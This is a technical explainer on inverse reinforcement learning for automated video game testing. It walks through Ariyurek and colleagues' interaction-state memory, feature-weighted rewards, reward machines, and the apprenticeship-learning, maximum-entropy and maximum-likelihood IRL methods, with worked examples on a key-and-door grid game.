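# Learning reward functions from human trajectories to build game-testing agents

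## Game testers, recorded play and the problem of inferring goals

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer goals from recorded behaviour. Before a video game goes on sale, testers play it to find bugs, and the studio can record every button they press. An IRL method uses those recordings to estimate a reward function, a rule that scores each situation and action in the game. A software agent can then use that rule to look for high-scoring play on levels the testers never saw.

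Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer brought this idea to game testing in *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents* (2019). To their knowledge, they were the first to propose human-like tester agents. They recorded 427 runs of play by 15 people on three small games, extracted goals from the recordings and gave those goals to agents. The doctoral thesis that followed, Arıyürek's *Automated Video Game Testing Using Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), defines a bug as a discrepancy between a game's design and its implementation, such as a wall that lets the player's character through or a door that opens without its key. The study left out visual defects such as flickering textures.

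### The key-and-door game

The three games run on GVG-AI (General Video Game AI), a research framework with about 120 two-dimensional single-player games, including versions of Zelda and Sokoban. A short text file defines each game's rules in VGDL (Video Game Description Language). Most of the rules specify what happens when two kinds of object touch.

The smallest game in the study has a board of six squares by seven. The player moves a character, the avatar, up, down, left or right. The avatar has to pick up a key and take it to a door, and the level ends in a win once the door is gone. On some levels the player has one more button, Use, which swings a sword at the square in front of the avatar. Leaving the sword aside, four rules cover the whole design:

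| Contact | Result |
|---|---|
| Avatar moves into a wall | Avatar steps back |
| Avatar without the key moves into the door | Avatar steps back |
| Avatar without the key moves onto the key | Key disappears, avatar now carries it |
| Avatar with the key moves into the door | Door disappears |

Because the rules are text, a researcher can plant a bug by editing them. Deleting the first rule, for example, lets the avatar walk through walls. A player who goes straight to the key and then to the door will win the level without noticing the bug.

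### Testing is different from playing to win

Most players stick to one goal, winning. Testers, as Arıyürek describes them, try one thing, then drop it and try another. They also have to check that losing works properly. In the second of the three games, a fire kills the avatar, and someone has to walk into the fire to confirm it. That run is a completed check for a tester, though it would be a mistake for an agent built to win.

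Ariyurek and colleagues built a baseline agent for the key-and-door game that followed only the route the designers intended, and it finished in fewer than 15 actions. In the recordings, some human testers took more than 100 actions on the same small board. In an example level with 27 wall squares, one key and one door, a tester who bumps into most of the reachable walls and then hits them with the sword will make several dozen moves before touching the door.

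Length alone is weak evidence of purpose, though. The participants had varying amounts of gaming and testing experience, and the researchers explained the rules and aims of each game but not how to test it, so some of those 100 actions may have been wandering. The comparison does show that a model of someone trying to win quickly would describe these recordings badly.

### Why replaying a recording breaks

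The simplest use of a tester's recording is to play it back. A tester goes through the game once while a tool stores the inputs, and the tool later feeds the same inputs to a new version of the game to check whether anything has stopped working. Programmers call this check a regression test. Ostrowski and Aroudj proposed a version for game studios that combined recording with hand-written test scripts in *Automated Regression Testing within Video Game Development* (2013). The technique is still in use. Mioto and Petrillo analysed 20 such tools mentioned in industry blogs in *A Mapping of Recording-based Game Test Automation Tools* (2025).

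A recording of button presses doesn't include the tester's reasons for pressing them. Suppose the avatar starts two squares to the left of the key, and the door is two squares above the key. The recording reads right, right, up, up. A designer then moves the key one square down. On playback, the avatar makes the same four moves, reaches the door without the key and steps back. The test fails even though the game has no bug.

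Ariyurek and colleagues point out that changing the avatar's starting direction is enough to break a replay. If the recording begins with a sword stroke at the wall on the right, but the avatar now starts facing down, the stroke hits whatever is below. Prasetya, Pastor Ricós and colleagues (2022), in *An Agent-based Approach to Automated Game Testing*, add that many games contain randomness, so a recording can break even if the level hasn't changed. They also note that designers often change layouts and move items during development, when a studio most needs its tests.

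Ariyurek and colleagues left replay tools out of their experiments for this reason, so they did not measure how often replay fails. The cause of failure is clear in grid games, where one lost step displaces every step after it. Replay is still exact and takes little effort when the game is unchanged and has no randomness.

Prasetya and colleagues' own solution is an agent that plans a new route each time. With their framework, iv4xr, a programmer can write a test as a sequence of goals, such as finding the key, picking it up, finding the door and using the key on it. The agent explores until it sees the key. The test still works when the layout changes because it specifies objects and outcomes but not moves. A programmer has to write the goals, but a tester's recording already contains some, and it may be possible to extract them.

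### Games as Markov decision processes

To infer goals from play, researchers first need a mathematical description of a game and of what it means to pursue a goal in it. The usual choice is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. In the key-and-door game a state records where everything is, which way the avatar faces and whether it has the key.
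- A is the set of actions: the four moves, Use, and doing nothing.
- T gives the transition probabilities. For each state and action, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state will be s′. With the four rules above the outcome is always certain, so every probability is 0 or 1. A game with randomly moving enemies would have values in between.
- R is the reward function, and R(s, a) is the number of points for taking action a in state s.
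- γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. This causes trouble in testing because bumping into a solid wall leaves the game state unchanged. The study therefore adds a memory of past contacts, called the interaction state.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from some starting state produces a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the agent tries to make their discounted total as large as possible:

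r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

If the only reward is 10 points for opening the door and γ is 0.95, the study's value, a run that opens the door on its eighth action earns 10 × 0.95⁷, or about 7.0. A run that opens it on the twelfth earns 10 × 0.95¹¹, or about 5.7. Discounting alone thus rewards the agent more for opening the door sooner.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the discounted total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. When the avatar is next to the door and holding the key, moving into the door has a Q-value of 10. Stepping away has a Q-value of at most 9.025 (10 × 0.95²), since the avatar then needs one move to come back and another to open the door. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best possible policy can pick the action with the highest Q-value without further planning.

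Reinforcement learning is the problem of finding a good policy by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward and a new state, and adjusts, without being told which action was right. It has to balance repeating actions that have brought rewards before with trying actions it knows little about, and a reward may arrive long after the actions that led to it.

The agents in the study use one of two methods to choose their moves. Sarsa, short for state–action–reward–state–action, stores an estimate of every Q-value. After each move, it corrects the estimate for the state and action just used by the rule Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and α sets the size of the correction. Because each correction uses the estimate for the next step, Sarsa can learn before a run ends, and it does not require T.

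Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) builds a tree of possible futures from the current state. It repeatedly follows a promising branch, adds a new position, plays on from there with quick, often random moves, and uses the resulting score to update the positions along the branch. After a time limit, 300 milliseconds in the study, it makes the move that looks best and searches again from the new state.

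### From behaviour back to reward

Both methods need a reward function before they can start. A reward for winning can be as simple as 10 points for reaching the door. Arıyürek considers a testing objective harder to write by hand because testing involves many more parts of the game. Whoever writes it must decide, for example, how many points to give for bumping into a wall compared with swinging a sword at the key. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe more generally that a reward with several conflicting parts can take a lot of trial and error to balance.

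Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the problem around. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour. They started from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP and asked for the reward function. They had two uses in mind: acquiring a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They gave algorithms for the convenient case in which the whole policy is known, and another for the realistic case of a finite set of trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run:

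τ = (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …

Arora and Doshi define the inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) problem as finding the reward function that best explains a set of trajectories, given the states S, actions A, transition function T and discount factor γ. In game testing, the trajectories are recordings of play. If the avatar in a recording strikes one wall after another with its sword on its way to the door, a sensible reward function gives points for striking walls and for reaching the door. Other reward functions would also fit the recording, and Ng and Russell already treated this ambiguity as the key difficulty.

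Ariyurek and colleagues acknowledge that a person testing without a script may not play close to optimally for any single reward, so they split each recording into pieces before interpreting it.

A reward function is useful because it may still apply when the level changes. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, use the example of a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. A robot that copies the expert's turns has nothing to copy at a junction the expert never visited. If it has learned instead that the expert prefers fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in none of the examples. Arora and Doshi note more generally that a small change in how the environment responds can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function stays valid and at most needs extending to the new states.

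A learned reward carries over to a new level only if it refers to things that level also has. A point for hitting a wall works on any level with walls, while a point for standing on the square in column three, row four is a valid reward but useless on another map. Ariyurek and colleagues rejected two earlier IRL methods partly because those methods define a person's sub-goals as particular states. Even when the reward carries over, the agent must learn or search for a route again on every new level.

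### Recovering a reward, reproducing behaviour, finding bugs

An agent built from a tester's recordings might learn the tester's actual reward function, behave as the tester does, or find bugs. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others.

Recovery of the reward is the hardest to check. Comparing the numbers directly is a poor test, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and two reward functions that agree almost everywhere can produce quite different behaviour if they differ at a few important states. Arora and Doshi recommend comparing the values of the expert's policy and the learned policy under the true reward. Researchers know the true reward when they wrote it themselves for a simulated expert, but nobody knows it for a human tester.

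Behaviour can match without the right reward. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, meaning countable events such as wall contacts, with a weight vector w of length at most 1. Write μ(π) for the discounted feature totals that policy π can expect, and π* for the expert's policy. If the two sets of totals differ by no more than a small amount ε, then, as Gammelli and colleagues show,

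|w·μ(π) − w·μ(π*)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(π*)‖ ≤ ε.

The agent's long-run score is within ε of the expert's for every permitted w, including the unknown true one. So a close imitation doesn't prove that the method has found what the tester wanted.

Ariyurek and colleagues took a similar approach to measuring how closely an agent's run resembled a tester's. They counted each kind of contact in both runs and compared the frequencies using cross-entropy, which measures how badly one set of frequencies predicts the other. They left out positions and directions, which depend on the layout. The counts also don't record the order of events, so an agent could score well while doing the tester's checks in a different order.

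The bugs found depend on the level as well as on the tester. An agent that copies a tester faithfully also misses what the tester overlooked. In the key-and-door game, one agent using MCTS exposed a bug involving fake walls in some runs because randomness in its search led it to walls that the tester it imitated had never tried.

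## Recording what a tester has already tried

A tester who bumps into a solid wall knows that the wall works and can move on to the next one. The bump doesn't change the board, so an agent that receives only the game state can't tell a wall it has just tested from one it hasn't.

### Why the game state is not enough

Suppose a researcher gives 1 point for every bump into a wall and 10 points for opening the door, which ends the level. With the study's discount of 0.95, an agent that bumps into one wall forever collects 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 points. Opening the door is never worth more than 10, so the best policy is to keep bumping into the wall. If the researcher cuts the wall reward to 0.1 points, endless bumping is worth only 2, and the agent goes straight to the door without testing any walls.

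No intermediate reward makes the agent bump into each wall once and move on, as a tester does. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value makes the same choice whenever it is in the same state. Bumping into a wall leaves the state unchanged, so the agent either never bumps into a given wall or keeps bumping into it forever.

The reward should depend on what happened earlier, which a Markov decision process doesn't allow. *Rewarding Behaviors*, by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, argues that this restriction is often inappropriate, especially for rewards. The usual remedy is to add the relevant history to the state. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) explains that to reward an agent only the first time it reaches a goal, the state needs one extra bit that records whether the agent has reached it before.

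Ariyurek and colleagues give a further reason that is specific to testing. A bug can stop the board from changing when it should. If the rule that removes the door is missing, nothing happens when an avatar with the key walks into the door, even though the tester has carried out the check. Human testers keep track of such checks on paper, with a tool or in their heads. Ariyurek compares this to depth-first search, which explores a network and marks each visited point to avoid going round in circles.

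### The interaction state

The study's memory is built from interactions. An interaction is one contact between two objects, written as

ζ = ⟨η₀, η₁, Pos, Dir, Type, AvatarState⟩

- η₀ and η₁ are the two objects, such as the avatar and a wall.
- Pos is the square where they meet, counted from ⟨0, 0⟩ in the top left corner.
- Dir is the direction of the first object.
- Type is Move or Use.
- AvatarState is the avatar's condition, here whether it has the key.

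The objects and the position are required in each interaction, and the other entries are optional. For example, if the avatar walks up into a wall in the top row before it has found the key, the interaction might be ⟨Avatar, Wall, ⟨2, 0⟩, ↑, Move, NoKey⟩.

The interaction state is a stack of 12 grids, each the same size as the board. Every cell holds a number, the count of contacts on that square. The grids form three groups of four, with one grid per direction in each group:

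| Layers | Contacts counted |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | The avatar moves into another object |
| 5–8 | The avatar applies Use to another object |
| 9–12 | Everything else, such as a pushed water bucket moving or an enemy touching another object |

This gives 504 counts for the six-by-seven board. The state in the Markov decision process now consists of the game state and the interaction state. Bumping into a wall changes the interaction state, so the agent can learn a high Q-value for bumping into an unmarked wall and a low one for bumping into it again once it is marked.

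This memory works only if the game engine reports every contact, including those with no visible effect. Ariyurek and colleagues had to modify GVG-AI slightly to get this information. The grids also end at the edge of the board, but some bugs let the avatar walk off it. The researchers treated everything outside the board as floor. This caused problems during training, so they added a penalty for exploring there.

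The layers don't separate contacts by the avatar's condition, either. If the avatar pushes at the door without the key and later returns with it from the same side, both contacts belong to the same cell, although the design gives them different results. The researchers clear the memory whenever an agent finishes a goal, so the overlap matters only when both attempts fall under the same goal.

### From contacts to rewards

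The counts say what has happened but not what it is worth. For that, the study uses features:

φ = ⟨η₀, η₁, Weight, Method, Type, Rep, AvatarState⟩

Weight is the reward, and Rep is the repetition limit, the number of times the agent can collect that reward. Method is the direction preference, which sets whether contacts from different directions count separately (Each) or as the same thing (All). A feature contains no position, so it carries over to other levels.

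For human-like agents, an algorithm estimates the weights from recordings. For synthetic agents, which get their goals from the game's design, Ariyurek and colleagues set the values by hand. They gave every feature taken from the design a weight of 1 and the preference All. The limit was 1 for plentiful objects such as walls, 3 for movable objects and 2 for the rest. To encourage exploration, they also added a feature worth 0.01 for stepping on a floor square for the first time.

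When a contact occurs, the program calculates the reward as follows:

1. It looks for a feature with the same objects, type and avatar condition. If there is none, the agent receives a fixed reward, −1 in the experiments, and the counts stay as they are.
2. It looks up the count for that square, direction and type.
3. It compares the count with the repetition limit. If the limit has been reached, the agent doesn't get the weight and the count stays the same.
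4. Otherwise it pays the weight and raises the count. Under Each it raises one cell, and under All it raises the cells for all four directions.

Both the article and the thesis write the comparison in step 3 as "count ≤ Rep". Taken literally, this would let an agent with a limit of 1 collect the reward twice, at a count of 0 and again at a count of 1. Since both texts define Rep as the maximum number of times the reward can be collected, the comparison should be "count < Rep".

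Now take a single wall square in the middle of the board and a feature for walking into walls with weight 1 and limit 1. The avatar bumps into the square from the left, does so again, then walks round and bumps into it from below. The counts are in the order up, down, left, right:

| Contact | Counts under Each | Reward | Counts under All | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – | 0, 0, 0, 0 | – |
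| Moves right into the wall | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Moves right into it again | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Moves up into it from below | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

The avatar earns 2 points under Each and 1 under All. Hitting the same wall with the sword could still earn a reward under a separate feature, because Use has its own layers.

The choice between Each and All affects which bugs an agent is likely to find. Suppose a wall is solid from the left but lets the avatar through from below. Under All, the agent has no reason to try the wall from below once it has tried it from the left. It still has a reason to under Each, but it also uses more moves on every wall that works correctly.

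### How quickly the number of states grows

The example level has 27 wall squares. If the memory records only whether each one has been tested, there are up to 2²⁷ configurations, about 134 million. If the walls form a closed border, the avatar can't touch the four corner squares, and the maximum falls to 2²³, about 8.4 million. If the memory records sword strokes separately, each wall square has four possible conditions, and the maximum for all 27 squares rises to 4²⁷, about 18 quadrillion.

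Each memory configuration can occur with many game states. On a 42-square board with 27 walls, the avatar can occupy any of 15 squares, face four ways, and either have the key or not. That makes up to 120 game states, or about 16 billion combined states when multiplied by the 134 million memory configurations.

An agent will visit only a tiny fraction of these combined states. A table of Q-values stores separate values for each one, so what the agent learns in one state doesn't carry over to the others. An agent that has learned the way to the door with one wall marked has to learn it again with two walls marked, even though the way is the same.

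Ariyurek and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for tabular methods, such as their version of Sarsa. They note that one interaction state takes under 2 kilobytes in their largest game, but the learning problem comes from the number of configurations rather than the size of each one. In that game they allowed only All, to save memory. Monte Carlo tree search is less affected because it builds a new tree for each move, and the problem returns only if it reuses old trees.

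For Sarsa, they suggest replacing the table with a function approximator, such as a neural network, which can give similar estimates for similar states. They left this for future work, but research on exploration provides some evidence for it. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023) trained neural-network agents with rewards that depend on how often the agent has visited each place. One of these rewards is 1 for a first visit and 0 afterwards, like a feature with a limit of 1. Some agents received the visit counts as part of their input, while others had the same reward without the counts.

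The agents with the counts generally covered more of the three test mazes and of a large 3D map. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, three learning algorithms came close to the best possible result only when they had the counts. One of those three had a built-in memory and could in principle have learned to count by itself. Results were mixed against a rival method that trains a separate policy for exploring. On the hardest version of one standard task, one algorithm scored 0.42 with the counts against 0.10 for the rival, but another scored 0.04 against 0.09. The study supports the general idea of giving a network the counts, but none of its agents was looking for bugs, so it doesn't show that the idea would work for the 12 grids.

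Better estimates won't make the planning problem easy. In *Submodular Reinforcement Learning*, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) studied rewards that shrink as an agent repeats itself. In one example, an agent collects items from several groups and earns nothing more from a group once it has taken a set number, much like a repetition limit. They noted that adding all visited states to the current state makes the number of states grow exponentially. They also proved that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best one for every such problem, even in an environment without randomness. This is a worst-case result, and their own method, which favours the action with the largest additional gain, did well in a range of simulated tasks.

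Prajapat and colleagues also show that an agent doesn't need the history if the environment has no randomness, the starting position is fixed and the agent knows how many steps have passed. It can then follow a fixed schedule of actions, which for a game tester would be little better than a replay.

### Games that are not grids

For other kinds of game, Ariyurek and colleagues suggest copying the visual environment and marking the tested places on the copy, which they think a program could do automatically. Designers could add layers for whatever distinctions matter in their game. If only a few objects are important, such as keys and doors, a list of those objects could replace the copy. A list with one key and one door, each tested or untested, has only four configurations. However, the agent gets no credit for testing anything that isn't on the list. The researchers tried neither version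 and named 3D games as future work.

### Reward machines

Other researchers have developed more general ways to give a reward function a memory. The best known is the reward machine, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) describes as a small diagram of states and transitions that runs alongside the environment. Events in the environment move the machine between states, and its current state determines which rewards apply. In the paper's example, a coffee-delivery robot earns nothing in the machine's initial state. Picking up coffee moves the machine to another state, in which delivering it to the office earns a reward.

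An agent using a reward machine chooses its actions based on the environment state and the machine state, just as a tester agent uses the game state and the interaction state. A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can't count visits indefinitely, but the interaction state doesn't require that because each count stops rising at the repetition limit. On any one level, a reward machine could therefore replace the 12 grids. It would need a separate state for every combination of counts, which for 27 walls again means up to 134 million states.

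*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a reward machine, which makes its description much shorter. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds variables for a similar reason, since ordinary reward machines can need very many states when a task involves large numbers. A shorter description doesn't reduce the number of situations the agent faces, because the counter values are still part of its state.

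Reward machines do let an agent learn more from each real step. Because the agent has access to the machine's rules, it can work out what reward the same step would have earned in other machine states. A tester agent that bumps into a wall once could learn what reward that bump would earn given many different memories of earlier bumps. But this requires a learning method that can use experience from any policy, and Sarsa learns only from the policy it is following. There are also 134 million configurations, so the agent could consider only a sample of them at each step.

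In all these approaches, a person normally decides in advance what the memory should contain. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, try to learn it from behaviour instead. They look for cases where an agent reaches the same state by two different routes and then behaves differently. Because the state is the same, the difference must come from something the agent remembers. For example, a tester might hit a wall on the first visit and ignore it on the second. Their method searches for a reward machine, and a set of events that drive it, consistent with all such cases.

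They tested the method on small grid worlds. Its guarantee requires knowing how the agent behaves after every possible history up to a certain length. A length equal to the number of environment states times the square of the number of machine states is sufficient. For a board with 120 game states and a memory of three walls, which takes eight machine states, that is 120 × 8², or 7,680 steps. The testers' recordings on the smallest game were mostly far shorter, and each shows only one history. Ariyurek and colleagues avoided needing this much data by deciding beforehand that a tester remembers where a contact happened, from which direction, whether it was a move or a use, and how many times.

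## Estimating feature weights from a trajectory

Once a researcher has decided what an agent remembers and which contacts count as features, only the feature weights remain to be estimated. A recording shows which contacts a tester made and how often, but not how much the tester cared about each one. IRL methods estimate this from the tester's choices.

### Rewards as weighted sums

Most of the methods below assume a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of features:

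R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₖfₖ(s, a)

The value fᵢ(s, a) is 1 if action a in state s triggers feature i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. Three features in the key-and-door game are bumping into an untested wall, hitting an untested wall with the sword, and opening the door. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 10, a run that bumps into five walls, hits four and opens the door earns 5 + 2 + 10 = 17 points before discounting. IRL estimates the three weights from runs like this one.

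Estimating three feature weights takes far less data than estimating a separate reward for every state. Vroman (2014) points out in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that methods with a separate reward for each state give inaccurate estimates for states the expert never visited. A weight for hitting walls, however, applies to every wall, including those the tester never encountered.

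A weighted sum can't express a value that depends on a combination of features. Vroman gives the example of a grid in which a square is worth something only if it is both red and striped. If each property is worth nothing alone, their sum is also nothing. Vroman replaces the sum with a more flexible model, such as a decision tree. Ariyurek and colleagues instead include the avatar's condition in the feature, so moving into the door with the key can have a different weight from moving into it without the key. This requires a designer to think of such combinations beforehand.

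### Matching the tester's totals

Under a linear reward, two policies with the same discounted feature totals get the same score, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to imitate an expert without knowing the expert's weights. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
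2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The weight vector can have a length of at most 1.
3. Stop if that margin is no larger than a small number ε.
4. Otherwise, calculate the best policy for those weights, add its totals to the list and return to step 2.

Suppose the starting policy goes straight to the key and then to the door. The tester bumped into many more walls, so step 2 produces a high weight for walls. The next policy bumps into every wall but never uses the sword, which the tester did use, so the next weights favour the sword.

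Abbeel and Ng proved that the algorithm always finishes, and that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also calculated how many recordings are enough to guarantee, with probability 1 − δ, a score within ε of the expert's:

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k / δ)

Here k is the number of features, and no single reward is larger than 1. With three features, a discount of 0.95 and a highest possible score of 20, the formula gives about 11,500 recordings for at least a 95% chance of coming within 1 point of the expert. This is a worst-case figure, so a researcher may need far fewer, but Ariyurek and colleagues had only 427.

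The algorithm returns a list of policies. A person can choose one, or a program can pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average totals close to the expert's. Individual runs can still differ greatly from the expert's. For example, if a tester checks half the walls in every run, an agent that checks either all the walls or none, with equal probability, has the same average but never checks half the walls in a run.

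Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may not recover the expert's actual reward. That matters if a studio wants to use the weights on a new level, because matching the totals on the old level guarantees nothing about the new one.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Many policies, and many mixtures of policies, can have the same feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to choose among them. They look at all the ways of assigning probabilities to trajectories that reproduce the expert's average totals, and take the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads the probability most evenly. The model then has no preference for any trajectory beyond what the totals require. In a game without randomness, the probability of a trajectory τ is

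P(τ) = exp(w·F(τ)) / Z

F(τ) lists how often each feature occurs in τ, and w·F(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(w·F) over all possible trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

The best weights are the ones that make the recordings most probable. To find them, a program compares the tester's average count for each feature with the count the model predicts. If the tester bumps into ten walls per run and the model predicts six, the program raises the weight for walls. It stops when the counts agree, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies to the result. In games without randomness, the search can't get stuck on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

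The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so a program can't list them all. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the last step, adding up exp(reward) for all the ways to continue from each state. Those sums give the probability of each action. A second pass, forwards from the start of the game, gives the expected number of visits to each state. For games with randomness, the formula is an approximation that assumes chance events have little effect on how people behave.

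### Scoring one action at a time

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) introduced maximum likelihood IRL (MLIRL), which treats every recorded action as a separate choice. The paper is mainly about sorting trajectories by the intention behind them, and MLIRL estimates the weights for each intention.

MLIRL assumes that the expert is most likely to take the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes takes another, and that this happens more often when the Q-values are close together. The probability of action a in state s is

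π(s, a) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum runs over all the actions b available in the state. This rule is the Boltzmann policy, and β (beta) sets how strongly the choice depends on the Q-values. The Q-values in turn depend on the feature weights:

Q(s, a) = w·f(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) B(s′)

B(s′) = Σ_b π(s′, b) Q(s′, b)

In MLIRL, B(s′) is the Boltzmann average of the next state's Q-values, in which actions with higher Q-values count for more. The usual formula for the best policy uses the highest Q-value instead. If a state has two actions worth 10 and 9, the maximum is 10, while the Boltzmann average is 9.62 for β = 0.5 and 9.99 for β = 5. The maximum has a kink wherever a different action becomes the best, but the average changes smoothly with the feature weights, so a program can always calculate which way to adjust each weight.

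The program judges a set of weights by the log-likelihood of the recording, which is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities of all the recorded actions:

L(w) = Σ log π(s, a)

It then moves the weights a small distance in the direction in which L rises fastest, with α as the step size:

w ← w + α∇L(w)

The whole algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose random weights.
2. Calculate the Q-values for those weights by applying the two formulas above repeatedly. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues apply them 100 times.
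3. Turn the Q-values into action probabilities.
4. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the recorded actions.
5. Adjust the weights to raise that sum, and return to step 2 until a set number of rounds is complete.

Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the calculation behind step 5. For one recorded action, the effect of weight wᵢ is

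∂ log π(s, a)/∂wᵢ = β[∂Q(s, a)/∂wᵢ − Σ_b π(s, b) ∂Q(s, b)/∂wᵢ]

The term ∂Q(s, a)/∂wᵢ is roughly how much of feature i an agent can expect to collect after taking action a. If the tester's action leads to more wall contacts than the model's average action would, the weight for walls goes up.

Step 2 takes a lot of computation because it covers every state. Even the small key-and-door board has billions of states when the interaction state is included, so a program would have to restrict the calculation to a small subset of them.

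The log-likelihood has one term per action, so a program can score any part of a recording separately. This is useful to Ariyurek and colleagues, who split recordings into pieces.

### Whole routes or single steps

Ziebart and colleagues use three equally good routes to show how their model differs from one that scores single actions. In the key-and-door game, the avatar might have one route to the door that starts to the left and two that start to the right and then split. The maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. In a model that scores single actions, left and right are equally good at the first junction, so the left-hand route has a probability of one half and the other two have one quarter each.

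The same recordings can therefore lead to different weights. If a tester goes left in half the runs, MLIRL finds no preference for any route. With equal rewards for all routes, the maximum entropy model predicts the left-hand route in only one third of runs, so it needs a bonus of ln 2, or about 0.69 points, on that route to match the recordings. Which weights are correct depends on whether the tester compares complete routes or decides at each junction.

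The assumption that people compare complete routes seems to fit taxi drivers slightly better than the assumption that they compare single actions. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, the maximum entropy model's most likely route overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, compared with 77.3% for a single-action model similar to MLIRL and 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route. The maximum entropy model also gave a typical real route about 2.9 times the probability that the single-action model did.

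Taxi drivers know their city and may plan a whole trip in advance, while a tester on an unfamiliar level may decide more from one moment to the next. That would suit MLIRL better, but the taxi data isn't enough to confirm this.

### What β means

β measures how much a point of reward affects the player's choice. At β = 0 the player picks at random, and as β grows the player comes closer to always taking the best action. When two actions differ by 1 point, the player takes the better one 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 5. Ratia and colleagues use the inverse, 1/β, and call it the temperature. They also note that an earlier method, Bayesian IRL, includes the same parameter as a measure of confidence in the expert.

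The user has to choose β before running MLIRL. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used 0.5, and Vroman later used 0.75. The recordings can't be used to estimate β, because β and the weights affect the probabilities only through their product. Doubling every weight doubles every Q-value, and halving β exactly cancels the change.

A small example shows what this means for the weights. A tester stands at a fork four times. A step one way touches a wall, a step the other way opens the door, and the run ends in both cases, so each Q-value is simply a feature weight. The tester goes to the wall three times and to the door once. If p is the probability of going to the wall, then

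p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(w_wall − w_door)))

The probability of the four recorded choices is p³(1 − p), which is highest at p = 3/4. It is about 0.105 there, compared with 0.0625 if the tester had no preference. Solving the equation for the weights gives

β(w_wall − w_door) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

| β | Weight of the wall minus weight of the door |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.22 |

MLIRL reaches this answer gradually. With β = 1 and both weights at 0, the model predicts two visits to the wall in four tries. The tester made three, so the gradient is +1 for the wall and −1 for the door. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 0.1 and −0.1, and the prediction rises to 2.2 visits. The steps get smaller as the prediction approaches three, and the weights settle at about 0.55 and −0.55. If both weights had started at 2, they would have settled at about 2.55 and 1.45. Both pairs fit the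 choices equally well because only the difference between the weights affects p.

The size of the difference is as uncertain as the weights. A split of three to one could come from a tester who strongly prefers walls but often makes mistakes, or from one who slightly prefers walls and chooses carefully. Multiplying all rewards by 5 doesn't change the behavior of an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value. But the scale matters once a designer adds rewards of a fixed size, such as the −1 that Ariyurek and colleagues give for a contact that matches no feature. An agent might accept that penalty to earn 1.10, but not to earn 0.22.

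Four choices are also weak evidence. A tester with no preference would go to the wall at least three times out of four with a probability of 5/16, or 31%. MLIRL outputs its best estimate without a margin of error. If the tester had chosen the wall all four times, there would be no best estimate, and the two weights would keep moving apart until the program stopped.

### Tests with simulated experts

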